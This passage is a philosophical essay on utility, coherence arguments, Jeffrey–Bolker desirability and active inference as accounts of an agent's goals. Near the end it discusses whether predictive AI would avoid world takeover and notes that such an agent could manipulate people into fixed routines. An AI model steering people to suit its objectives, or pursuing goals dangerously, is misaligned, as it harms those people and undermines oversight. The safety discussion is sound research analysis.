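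Emmy can stop the pump by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first gives the ranking banana, cherries, apple; reversing the second gives cherries, apple, banana; and reversing the third gives apple, banana, cherries. All three rankings are coherent, and each has a different fruit at the top. The argument gives her a reason to change something, but not to change one preference rather than another.

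She also loses money only if someone offers her the trades and she takes each one without thinking about the next. An agent who saw the sequence coming might refuse to start. Levine suggests that over time competition may still favour agents that look like utility maximisers, because the others lose resources to them. Competition may well favour particular aims too, such as acquiring resources. But this would be because agents with those aims survive more often in their surroundings, and other aims could be just as coherent.

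Completeness is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires it, because rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually holds. Most decision theorists ask instead that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the person could fill in the gaps without violating the other axioms. If the castaway has no view on whether she would rather live alone or with company, she may be able to fill that gap either way. Coherence then leaves her more choices than it leaves someone whose ranking is complete.

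### The twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah makes the more basic objection that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. He is responding to an argument that a very intelligent AI system would have no exploitable inconsistencies, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal in a dangerous way.

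Shah uses a construction from Everitt and colleagues, in which *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the agent's policy would choose action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. His example is a robot that only twitches. It scores ten out of ten over ten steps, because the function gives it a point for each twitch.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose its battery will die after ten steps, but plugging itself in on the fifth step, instead of twitching, would give it fifty more. The robot would lose one point and gain fifty, so constant twitching would no longer maximise the total. If the function instead gives zero for every step from the first one without a twitch onwards, plugging in scores only four in total, and constant twitching, which scores ten, is best again.

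The same trick works for things that are not agents, such as a stone. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains preferences, because most of its axioms are about lotteries. Shah points out that if the world is deterministic and we see only which history an agent chooses, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can always satisfy by ranking the chosen history above the rest. The robot's twitching does not show how it would rank lotteries, if it ranks anything.

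### Limits on what utilities may range over

A defender of coherence arguments can reply that a utility function should not be allowed to reward just any history. Without that restriction, Emmy could answer the money pump argument by saying that she values a history in which she trades fruit in circles, so she got what she wanted for her nine pence. The money pump argument therefore already assumes that she cares about what fruit and money she ends up with.

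The simplest restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time. This rules out Shah's function, unless the state includes a record of the past. A function that gives every state the same number would still fit the robot's behaviour, but it would fit any other behaviour equally well, so it can't predict the robot's twitches. The restriction is too narrow for people, who often care how something came about. A runner who wants to win a race, for example, would not be satisfied with just having the medal.

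Another restriction treats two histories as the same outcome if nobody is likely to care about the difference between them. It allows the runner's preference and excludes a preference for one exact sequence of twitches. But someone has to decide which differences are worth caring about before applying the axioms, and that decision doesn't follow from the axioms.

The *Comment* replies differently. It accepts that everything maximises some function, but claims that if it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. This is plausible, because we would need to know the robot's every twitch before we could write down its function, but if we know that a chess program is trying to win, we can predict, without knowing any of its moves, that it will probably beat us.

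Shah argues only that intelligence does not imply having goals, and treats whether people will deliberately build agents with goals as a separate question. So the replies can give coherence arguments some content, and Shah can still be right that this content comes from an added assumption about what agents care about. Ada and Ben satisfy all the restrictions anyway, because both of their functions are simple, depend only on the state of the room, and are useful for predicting which way they will turn the switch.

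### Reductive utility

For the castaway, the outcomes were three kinds of food. It is less obvious what the outcomes should be when an agent evaluates the whole world from inside it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), Abram Demski criticises a common answer that he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets:

- An agent's beliefs are about which possible world is actual, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
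- A function from worlds to numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- This function is computable. Given a description of a world and a margin of error, some program prints the world's utility to within that margin and then stops.

Demski objects that the first tenet starts from the universe instead of the agent. An agent infers both chairs and quarks from what it perceives, and it can have beliefs about chairs without having any about quarks. A utility function defined on physical configurations also has to change when the agent's theory of physics changes, which can cause an ontological crisis.

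Under the second tenet, if someone values beauty and a world is a list of facts about quarks, the function must contain a method for finding beauty in that list. The tenet also implies that someone who knew everything about a world could not be unsure how good it was, and that moral facts, if there are any, must follow from the other facts about the world.

The third tenet requires that an agent be able to compute its utility function. Demski argues that this excludes some preferences that a rational agent could have, even though it is hard to see how an agent could use a function that it could not compute. A program reads only a finite part of a world's description before it stops, so two worlds that agree on everything it reads must get nearly the same utility, even if they differ enormously later on.

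He had not seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, and he later admitted that he had set up "a false dichotomy". The tenets are separable, so a person could reject the first and define utility on worlds made of people, trees and tables, or keep the first two and allow utility functions that no program can compute.

### Valuing propositions

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory the mathematician Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a clear account of it. The theory assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is their average, weighted by probability:

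des(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)des(*A*) + *P*(*B*)des(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

Broome's swimmer might get cramp. Suppose she assigns swimming without cramp a probability of 0.18 and a desirability of 10, and swimming with cramp a probability of 0.02 and a desirability of −40. The desirability of swimming is then (0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × −40) / 0.20 = 5.

Swimming with cramp also has two possible outcomes. She might drown, with probability 0.002 and desirability −400, or survive, with probability 0.018 and desirability 0. The average, weighted by probability, is −40, as before. If she learns that a lifeguard halves her chance of drowning, the desirability of swimming with cramp rises to −20 and that of swimming rises to 7, although she dislikes drowning as much as before.

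In Bolker's version, every proposition can be divided again in this way, so no proposition describes a complete world. In reductive utility, the agent scores worlds first and calculates the value of a swim from those scores. In Jeffrey's theory, she values the swim directly, and the averaging rule requires that value to agree with the values of more detailed propositions. This suits an embedded agent, who could never describe a complete world. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

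Jeffrey's theory also avoids some strange gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery, and other theories require people to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Broome notes that propositions in Jeffrey's theory keep the probabilities the person actually gives them, so she doesn't have to imagine impossible causes.

Bolker showed that a pair of probability and desirability functions can represent an agent's preferences among propositions if those preferences are complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and meet two further conditions. The first is that "*A* or *B*" ranks between *A* and *B*. The second allows comparisons of probability using preferences alone. Suppose *A* and *B* both have desirability 10, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and *C* has desirability −10 and probability 0.1. Then "*A* or *C*" has desirability 5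 and "*B* or *C*" has 0. The agent prefers "*A* or *C*" because *A* is more probable than *B* and so outweighs *C* by more. If *A* and *B* were equally probable, the agent would be indifferent between "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*". The second condition requires this test of equal probability to give the same answer whichever *C* is used.

The theory excludes propositions with probability zero. Bolker defended this by arguing that a person can leave them out. But an embedded agent may be certain about its own choice. If Emmy is certain that she will take the ten-dollar bill, then "I take the five" has probability zero, and the theory assigns it no desirability.

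Philosophers also disagree about whether desirability should guide choices. Broome describes a game between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. If you think your twin will do the same as you with probability 0.9, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty has 1.6. But your choice does not cause hers, and you would get more by being nasty whatever she did. Broome replies that the theory works as an account of value even if it fails as an account of decision. Learning that you were going to be nice would be good news, because your twin would probably be nice too.

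If someone's preferences are coherent, they remain coherent when we reverse them all, because desirabilities that obey the averaging rule still obey it when we change all their signs.

### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

We might hope to learn at least what someone believes, and how strongly she wants things, from her coherent preferences. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory this is usually impossible. Suppose a farmer gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Bolker proved that other pairs of functions represent the same preferences. If we set the desirability of a certain truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", to zero, Broome writes them as

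*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*)[1 + *c* des(*A*)] and des′(*A*) = *a* des(*A*) / [1 + *c* des(*A*)]

Here *a* is positive, and *c* can be any number that keeps every new probability above zero. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, rain gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, while dry weather gets 0.25 and −2. The table also splits rain into light and heavy.

| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
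|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Rain or dry | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Light rain or dry | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Heavy rain or dry | 0.75 | −0.53 | 0.55 | −0.73 |
| Dry | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.25 | −2.0 |

Both desirability columns put the seven propositions in the same order, but dry weather is twice as probable as light rain on the first reading and less probable than light rain on the second. Such disagreements are unavoidable. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions on an infinite set of propositions must be the same if they agree on which of any two propositions is more probable.

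If the farmer's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, however, her preferences do fix her probabilities, because any *c* other than zero would make some probability negative.

The farmer may know that she gives rain a probability of 0.5, and we could ask her. The result shows only that her preferences among propositions do not contain this information. Ada and Ben still differ under this result, because every permitted change preserves the order of preferences, and theirs are opposite.

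### The procrastination paradox

Demski illustrates his objection to computable utility with the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button that it can press on any day, with no deadline. The outcome is worth 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. The agent can always wait one more day and still get 10, but if it waits every day, it gets −10.

We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. A program can search for a 1 and print 10 if it finds one. In the world 0000…, it searches forever, and even after a million zeros it can't print −10, because the next digit might be a 1. This utility function is therefore not computable, and reductive utility rules it out. Demski admits that a defender of reductive utility may see this as an advantage, since it removes the paradox.

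An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, so it doesn't have to search the string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. The agent's expected utility is 10 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = 0.

After one day without a press, the probability that the agent will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and the agent's expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days these are 1/5 and −6, and after ten they are 1/1025 and about −9.98. Each calculation is short, although no program can compute the utility of every complete world. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once. Demski uses this kind of example to show how an agent can update such preferences coherently, and does not claim that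 it solves the logical puzzle behind the paradox.

Ordinary probability theory also assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Emmy's program may logically imply that she will never press the button, but she may be unable to work this out even if she knows the program. Demski therefore prefers logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine explains that a logical inductor sets a price each day for every arithmetical sentence, as if the sentences were stocks, while a slow deductive process proves more theorems. A trader that risks a limited amount and uses a reasonably fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) cannot make unlimited profits from these prices.

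For example, "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7" might cost 0.1 until someone calculates the digit. Protection against traders resembles protection against money pumps, but it allows mistakes that are hard to exploit. In Demski's proposal, an agent can have expectations about how good things will be, and revise them in this way, without an underlying utility function.

Demski concedes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could procrastinate forever. Suppose that the prize for pressing starts at 10 and doubles every day, that never pressing is worth −10, and that the agent always gives a probability of 0.9 to pressing on some later day. On the first day, waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, which is more than the 10 for pressing. On the second day, it is worth at least 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35, which is more than 20. Waiting looks better on every later day too,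 so the agent never presses and ends up with −10.

The belief "I will press it eventually" is false, but no day's evidence contradicts it. Logical induction does not guarantee that an agent's probabilities converge to the truth about such statements. Demski compares the belief to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and logically consistent. The agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can and reached a coherent conclusion.

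Demski adds that people who built such a system might strongly object to its behavior, and he considers how to give it feedback that would prevent the mistake an unsolved problem. But the agent went wrong even by its own preferences. It preferred pressing the button to never pressing it, and believing that it would press the button did not make it do so.

### A defence of utility functions

In a critical review printed under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the reviewer agrees that saying what an agent's values are about is a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. A complete theory would specify the language of the propositions and how an agent changes their desirabilities after an observation. It would also need theorems showing that agents who follow it do well in some respect. The reviewer thinks Demski hopes to get all this from logical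 induction but has not shown that he can.

The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the simpler computable case first. Valuing propositions may not make the uncomputable case easy, either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if and only if this program halts after *n* steps. The agent can calculate the probability of a press on any particular day from what the possible programs do in that many steps. But the probability that it will ever press is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The agent's expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

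This is a strong reply to the suggestion that updating expectations is generally easier than computing utilities. Demski's agent could update its expectations because it had convenient initial probabilities. He could answer that a logical inductor needs only reasonable estimates of Ω, but then he cannot guarantee that the estimates are good enough to make it press the button.

The reviewer cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as evidence that an agent can still have a utility function when its world-model changes. In an infra-Bayesian theory, an agent may use a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it judges a plan by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. Suppose a picnic has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains, and the agent thinks only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The picnic's expected utility is between 1 and 7, so the agent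 values it at 1. An agent can therefore have a utility function without settling the questions about physics that its model leaves open.

The reviewer acknowledges that this approach has difficulties, chiefly a "monotonicity principle". Roughly, the agent's utility function can never count running an additional computation as bad. If suffering is a kind of computation, such an agent could not want there to be less of it. This formal theory does restrict what an agent can value, but most people who met the restriction would still think suffering is bad and conclude that the theory needed changing.

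## Can a goal be a prediction that the agent makes true?

The axioms of decision theory don't determine what the castaway should prefer. Predictions look more promising because observations can show that they are wrong. If a goal were a kind of prediction, agreement between predictions and observations might replace an external target. Active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats goals as predictions. It is a form of predictive processing, the view that the mind's basic task is to reduce errors in its predictions.

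### Updating a belief

Levine sets out active inference side by side with expected utility theory. In both, the agent uses a world-model to predict the hidden state of the world and the next observation. When the observation arrives, the ideal utility maximiser updates its belief exactly, by Bayes's rule. This requires a sum over every possible state, which Emmy could not carry out even in a world of 300 switches. An active-inference agent considers only a limited family of beliefs that it can store. From these it adopts the belief *q* with the lowest variational free energy:

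*F*(*q*, *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *q*(*z*) [ln *q*(*z*) − ln *P*(*x*, *z*)]

Here *x* is the observation, *z* is a possible hidden state, and *P*(*x*, *z*) is the probability the agent assigned beforehand to *x* and *z* occurring together.

Suppose Emmy wakes up in a mountain hut and thinks the window is equally likely to be open or shut. She would feel a draught with probability 0.8 if it is open and 0.2 if it is shut, and she does feel one. *P*(*x*, *z*) is therefore 0.4 for an open window and 0.1 for a shut one. Her free energy is 0.92 if she still gives the open window a probability of 0.5, or if she becomes certain that it is open. It is lowest, at 0.69, when she gives the open window a probability of 0.8, which is also the answer from Bayes's rule. If she could store probabilities only in quarters, she would settle on 0.75, with a free energy of 0.70.

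Rearranging the formula gives

*F*(*q*, *x*) = KL(*q* ‖ *P*(*z* | *x*)) − ln *P*(*x*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Emmy's belief is from the exact answer and is zero only when they are the same. The other part is her surprise at the draught, −ln 0.5 = 0.69. She has already felt the draught, so changing her belief can't reduce that surprise, and she has to act to avoid surprises in the future.

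### Choosing an action

To explain action, the theory adds a goal distribution *g*, a probability distribution over observations that records which ones the agent is to bring about. The agent looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with a low expected free energy:

*F*(π) = E[−ln *g*(*x*)] − *I*(*z*; *x*)

The first term adds up the surprise the agent expects at each future step, measured against its goal. The second adds up the information it expects each step's observation to give it about the hidden state.

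Leaving information aside for now, suppose Emmy is outside in winter, with *g*(warm) = 0.9 and *g*(cold) = 0.1. Her surprise relative to this goal is 0.11 if she is warm and 2.30 if she is cold. Putting on a coat will make her warm with probability 0.95, so her expected surprise is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22. She could also wait for the sun, which will warm her with probability 0.2, or lie down in the snow, which will certainly leave her cold.

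| Action | Probability of warmth | Expected surprise against *g* | Expected surprise against her own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put on the coat | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| Lie in the snow | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

Measured against *g*, the coat wins. In Levine's words, a goal is "a prediction the agent works to make true".

Levine also translates *g* into utilities. If we let *u* be the sum of ln *g*(*x*) over all the agent's observations, then minimising expected surprise against *g* is the same as maximising the expectation of *u*. Emmy's utilities are −0.11 for warmth and −2.30 for cold, and the expected utilities of her three actions are the negatives of the numbers in the third column. We can also turn utilities into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each utility and dividing each result by their total. Utilities of 2 for warmth and 0 for cold become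 probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

So a goal distribution can express any preference that a bounded utility function on observations can, but not a preference about something the agent never observes, such as Ann's happiness.

### The dark room problem

The best choice is different in the last column of the table, where we measure Emmy's surprise against her own prediction of what will happen. If she lies in the snow, she is certain she will be cold, and she is, so nothing surprises her. An agent that wanted only to predict correctly would choose the snow, much as the prediction-seeking agent chose its delusion box. Critics of predictive processing usually imagine a dark, silent room instead of snow, and ask why people don't look for one and stay there.

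Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston's answer is that people do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so being in one would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states Friston's answer more formally. The average surprise of a sequence of states, *H*[*S*], is lowest in the dark room, but an agent minimises *H*[*S* | *m*], its average surprise given its own model *m*, which includes prior beliefs such as an inherited aversion to dehydration.

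This answer moves us from the last column of the table back to the third. It solves the problem as long as the agent's prior beliefs favour warmth, water and daylight. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) asks whether such a solution explains anything, and compares it with a dispute between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that people do what others have rewarded them for doing. When Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music alone, Skinner answered that they reward themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it fitted everything. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will leave them", since we could equally say that people give to charity because they predict that they will.

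Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying in the dark with his eyes shut and predicting that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. Since these predictions would come true, a drive to reduce prediction error would give him no reason to get up, even when he was hungry.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that ordinary explanations are no better. Saying that someone gives to charity because she wants to be charitable does not explain much either. They also claim that the theory makes testable predictions once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations.

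The reply is fair but incomplete. Inferring Emmy's *g* from her choice of the coat and then using it to explain that choice would be circular, as it would be with a utility function. A goal distribution has content when we fix it before we look at the behaviour we want to explain, because its predictions, such as that Emmy will shut the window in the hut, could then be wrong. But then our prediction that she will seek warmth comes from the initial expectations rather than from the principle of minimising surprise, which would fit a creature that sought cold just as well.

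### Curiosity

The information term offers another solution to the dark room problem. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that wants to avoid prediction errors in the long run should explore now, even if exploring surprises it for a while, because it will predict better later.

Suppose Emmy's feelings of warmth and cold indicate her body temperature without error. The information she expects from an action then equals the expected surprise in the last column. Subtracting it gives an expected free energy of 0.02 for the coat, 1.36 for waiting and 2.30 for the snow. Nothing is subtracted for the snow because she already knows how it will feel.

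But curiosity alone does not make her put on the coat. If her goal distribution assigns warmth and cold a probability of 0.5 each, the expected surprise against it is 0.69 whatever she does. Subtracting the information leaves 0.19 for waiting, 0.49 for the coat and 0.69 for the snow. She now waits and shivers, because waiting has the least certain result.

The information term can also override a goal. Suppose a stove would warm Emmy for certain. With the original *g*, the stove's expected free energy is 0.11, since she would learn nothing from it, and she prefers the coat despite its small risk of cold. If we double her utilities, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into about 0.988 and 0.012, the stove scores 0.01 and the coat 0.03, so she chooses the stove. Doubling the utilities would make no difference to an ordinary utility maximiser, but here it changes how much warmth the agent will give up for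 information. Someone therefore has to choose the scale of *g* as well as its ranking of outcomes.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead the agent is supposed to look: a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. They add that people replay favourite songs, which teach them little, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip that will not improve her later predictions.

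The patient is a problem for Seth and colleagues' explanation, in which learning benefits the agent later, but not for Levine's formula, which assigns value to information itself, whether or not the agent lives to use it. The song is harder to explain, because a listener who knows every note gains no information from it, so only *g* can account for her choice. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free energy principle, the general form of the theory, as a framework for producing testable models, such as models of eye movements, rather than as a testable hypothesis itself. That may be a good reason for scientists to use it, but because it is compatible with any *g*, an agent can't use it to decide which *g* to have.

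### Why not change the prediction?

On the predictive account, a thirsty person predicts that he is drinking water, and then drinks to make the prediction true. Sun and Firestone ask why he doesn't stop predicting it, which would be easier than finding water.

Perhaps a person can't revise the prediction that he will drink, because evidence cannot change some predictions. Sun and Firestone, following Klein, reply that people do revise it. They stop drinking when they hear that the water is unsafe, when they are fasting for religious reasons, or when they go on hunger strike. We could build these exceptions into the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. And if we keep adding exceptions, we end up describing what people do rather than explaining it.

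Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that predictions differ in precision, which is the confidence the brain places in them. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and friends. For a time, a hunger striker's political commitments have higher precision than her predictions about food.

This explains how one prediction can give way to another, but it creates a problem when the prediction is about the agent's actual condition. Suppose Emmy's standing prediction is that her body temperature is 37°C, and her senses indicate 35°C. If each has a normal distribution, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision. With weights of 9 for the prediction and 1 for the senses, she concludes that she is at 36.8°C. That is still 1.8°C above what she senses, and she can remove the difference by warming up. But she also believes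 that she is almost warm when she is dangerously cold, whereas people can know exactly how cold they are and want to warm up all the more because of it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues partly accept this drawback. They think an effective agent has to be somewhat overconfident, and they cite research that associates depression with greater realism and less motivation. They call useful predictions of this kind "optimistic".

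Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", which is like the dark room but has a drip for nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. Most people would still leave. If they leave because they optimistically predict hikes and dinners with friends, something must make those predictions optimistic. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of meditation alone. Being optimistic means predicting what one wants, so the explanation seems to rely on the desires that prediction was meant to replace.

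They also describe predictions that people hope to prove wrong. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions drove action as the theory describes, her prediction should make her drink more, and the friends who heard it should encourage her.

Levine's version avoids this result by separating the prediction of what will happen under each policy from a second distribution, *g*. If *g* gives drinking too much a probability of 0.1 and she expects to do so with probability 0.8, her expected surprise against *g* is 1.86. If her friends' help would lower the probability to 0.3, the expected surprise falls to 0.76, so she asks for help. This works only because *g* is not what she thinks will happen. Emmy can likewise be certain that she will be cold in the snow while her *g* gives cold a probability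 of 0.1. If both numbers were predictions of the same event, she would be contradicting herself. A goal in this version has the mathematical form of a prediction, but the agent treats it like a desire and tries to make the world match it.

Even if we can write every goal as a prediction, brains may not represent goals that way. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, notes that the theory's standard versions contain no desires, drives or reward signals, and that correcting errors takes time that an animal facing a lion does not have. He accepts that prediction error explains some abilities well, such as certain kinds of motor control, but objects that a formula can fit behaviour exactly without describing the mechanism that produces it.

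### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Computer scientists have built agents that seek predictable states with no separate goal. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm called "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step, the agent fits a probability distribution *p* to the states it has visited so far in the current episode. Its reward for entering the next state *s* is ln *p*(*s*). The agent also takes the distribution into account when it acts, so it can learn to accept a surprise now to reach states that it will find familiar later.

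Suppose such an agent has been warm in nine steps out of ten, and *p* records these frequencies. It gets −0.11 for another warm step and −2.30 for a cold one. These are Emmy's utilities from the coat example, but here they come from the agent's own history. If it had been cold in nine steps out of ten, it would get more for a cold step than for a warm one.

The agents played Tetris and two scenarios from a version of the game Doom, in which enemies throw fireballs. They also controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None received a reward for the task itself. In Tetris, after 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, which matched an agent trained directly on the game's penalty for dying. Agents that sought novelty did worse as training went on, because they piled up the blocks in more and more varied patterns. The robot learned to brace itself at the edge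 of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

These results are surprisingly good for an objective that seems to favor staying in a dark room. Berseth and colleagues explain them by the instability of the environments. In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing useful sees more and more new arrangements. The agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar.

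Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing how varied the states were (their entropy) under different policies. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than that of an agent acting at random, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 higher, because random play already produces nearly as much variety as the game allows. In one Doom scenario, the surprise minimiser's entropy was 43.1 lower than random, and the novelty seeker's was 0.3 lower. The Atari game Berzerk is more stable. The surprise minimiser's entropy there was 2.9 lower than random, and the novelty seeker's was 17.2 higher. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent in a stable world can avoid surprise without learning to do much.

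In another test, enemies chase the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end. The doors move between episodes, so looking for them increases surprise at first. With surprise minimisation alone, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. When the experimenters added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors and reach safety. The safe room is a kind of dark room, where nothing disturbs the agent, and reaching it takes skill only because the rest of the maze is dangerous.

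The experiments show that a drive for predictability can produce useful behaviour when disorder and failure go together, as they do in Tetris. The games' designers created this link, and a similar one may have existed in many of the natural environments where evolution took place. The same agent would be useless to a player who wanted high, untidy towers. When Berseth and colleagues initialized *p* with a picture of a checkerboard pattern, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. The pattern then works as a goal distribution whose content came from the experimenters.

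### Prediction error as a theory of human values

Gordon Worley, who works on AI alignment, has proposed that human values could be based on prediction error. He pictures the brain as a hierarchy of control systems like thermostats, each comparing its input with a prediction. A system sends a positive signal when the error is small and a negative one when it is large, and "good" and "bad" are our names for how these signals feel. On this theory, familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and people whose behaviour is hard to predict seem creepy. Worley hopes researchers can one day read values more directly from the brain, instead of inferring them from behaviour.

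One commenter on the proposal objected that reinforcement-learning agents often learn more when their designers reward them for entering unpredictable states. Evolution may have produced a similar reward in people, in which case they would partly enjoy surprise. He also pointed out that almost any agent seems to prefer predictability once it knows its surroundings. For example, someone who eats the same few dishes every week may like the dishes rather than the routine.

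SMiRL qualifies the first objection, since novelty-seeking agents did badly in unstable games. But the maze agent needed a novelty bonus to find the safe room, and the humanoid needed one to walk well on a moving treadmill. Neither seeking novelty nor avoiding surprise is best everywhere, so an argument about which one evolution would have favoured depends on our ancestors' environment.

The commenter's other objection is about the difference between predicting something and wanting it. If Bob predicts that the bridge will hold, he plans to drive across it, but if he only wants it to hold, he inspects it and looks for another route. Anyone who hears Alice say something about the bridge needs to know whether she is expressing a prediction or a desire. A theory that reduces wanting to predicting has to explain why people find this difference so useful.

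Worley replied that each control system in the brain minimises prediction error locally, but the brain as a whole does not. Many of these systems have predictions that are fixed, or nearly fixed, at levels that helped our ancestors survive. Another system might expect a certain amount of surprise and cause restlessness when there is too little. The commenter doubted that one such system could outweigh all the others, which would be steering the person away from surprise. He also asked why a fixed level should be called a prediction, since a thermostat set to 20°C does not predict that the room will be at 20°C.

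Worley then agreed that he probably just meant control systems with set points. This makes the theory more plausible but removes most of what was distinctive about it. Another commenter suggested that some of these systems control blood sugar, others control how much company or variety we have, and only a few control the accuracy of our predictions. If so, our values are in the set points, and "minimise the error" describes all of these systems.

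### A predictor of human behaviour

The philosopher William Ratoff has used predictive processing to argue for optimism about AI. According to a summary by Beren Millidge, who co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, Ratoff argues that a predictive processing agent acts to reduce its prediction errors. If it learns from a record of human behaviour, it will expect people's usual behaviour and behave the same way. People are mostly moral and very rarely try to take over the world, so the agent will not try either. Ratoff adds that the first superintelligent systems are likely to work this way, because the brain does.

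Millidge accepts that an agent would probably be safe if it only made its behaviour as likely as possible given the human record. But it would behave like an average person, so nobody would have much reason to build it. People want very capable systems to do things people can't, and the human record contains no examples of those things.

His more basic reply is that predictive processing does not specify which two things the agent compares. An agent that compares its sensations with what it predicted from human data imitates humans, while one that compares the state of the world with a desired state written in by a designer pursues whatever goal the designer chose. Engineers who use predictive methods for control generally take the second approach and write the desired state as a prior distribution. This is a practical use of Levine's translation between *g* and utilities.

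Millidge may be too optimistic about the imitator. An agent that acts to reduce its prediction errors can copy people, but it can also make them easier to copy, for example by keeping them to a fixed routine. He mentions the dark room problem as one way such agents could fail. To rule it out, the designers would have to hold the human record fixed as the standard and stop the agent from influencing the data. The agent would then have a target that does not depend on its own predictions, and its safety would come from the record the designers chose.

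### Is the goal distribution an external target?

A goal distribution can come from several places. If Emmy's designer writes it into her memory, it is an external target like any other function a designer supplies, and the mathematics of surprise adds only a convenient notation. An animal inherits some of its expectations about food and temperature. These expectations don't come from its present opinions, but nobody chose them as a standard for the animal either. A person can also reject them, as Sun and Firestone's ascetic does whenever she fasts.

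Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish living systems, whose goals come from their own self-regulation, from artificial ones that people build to meet objectives set from outside. They also warn that an observer can describe even a simple feedback device as acting on a model when that model exists only in the observer's description. If *g* exists only in such a description, it is not the device's aim, just as twitching is not the aim of the robot that only twitches.

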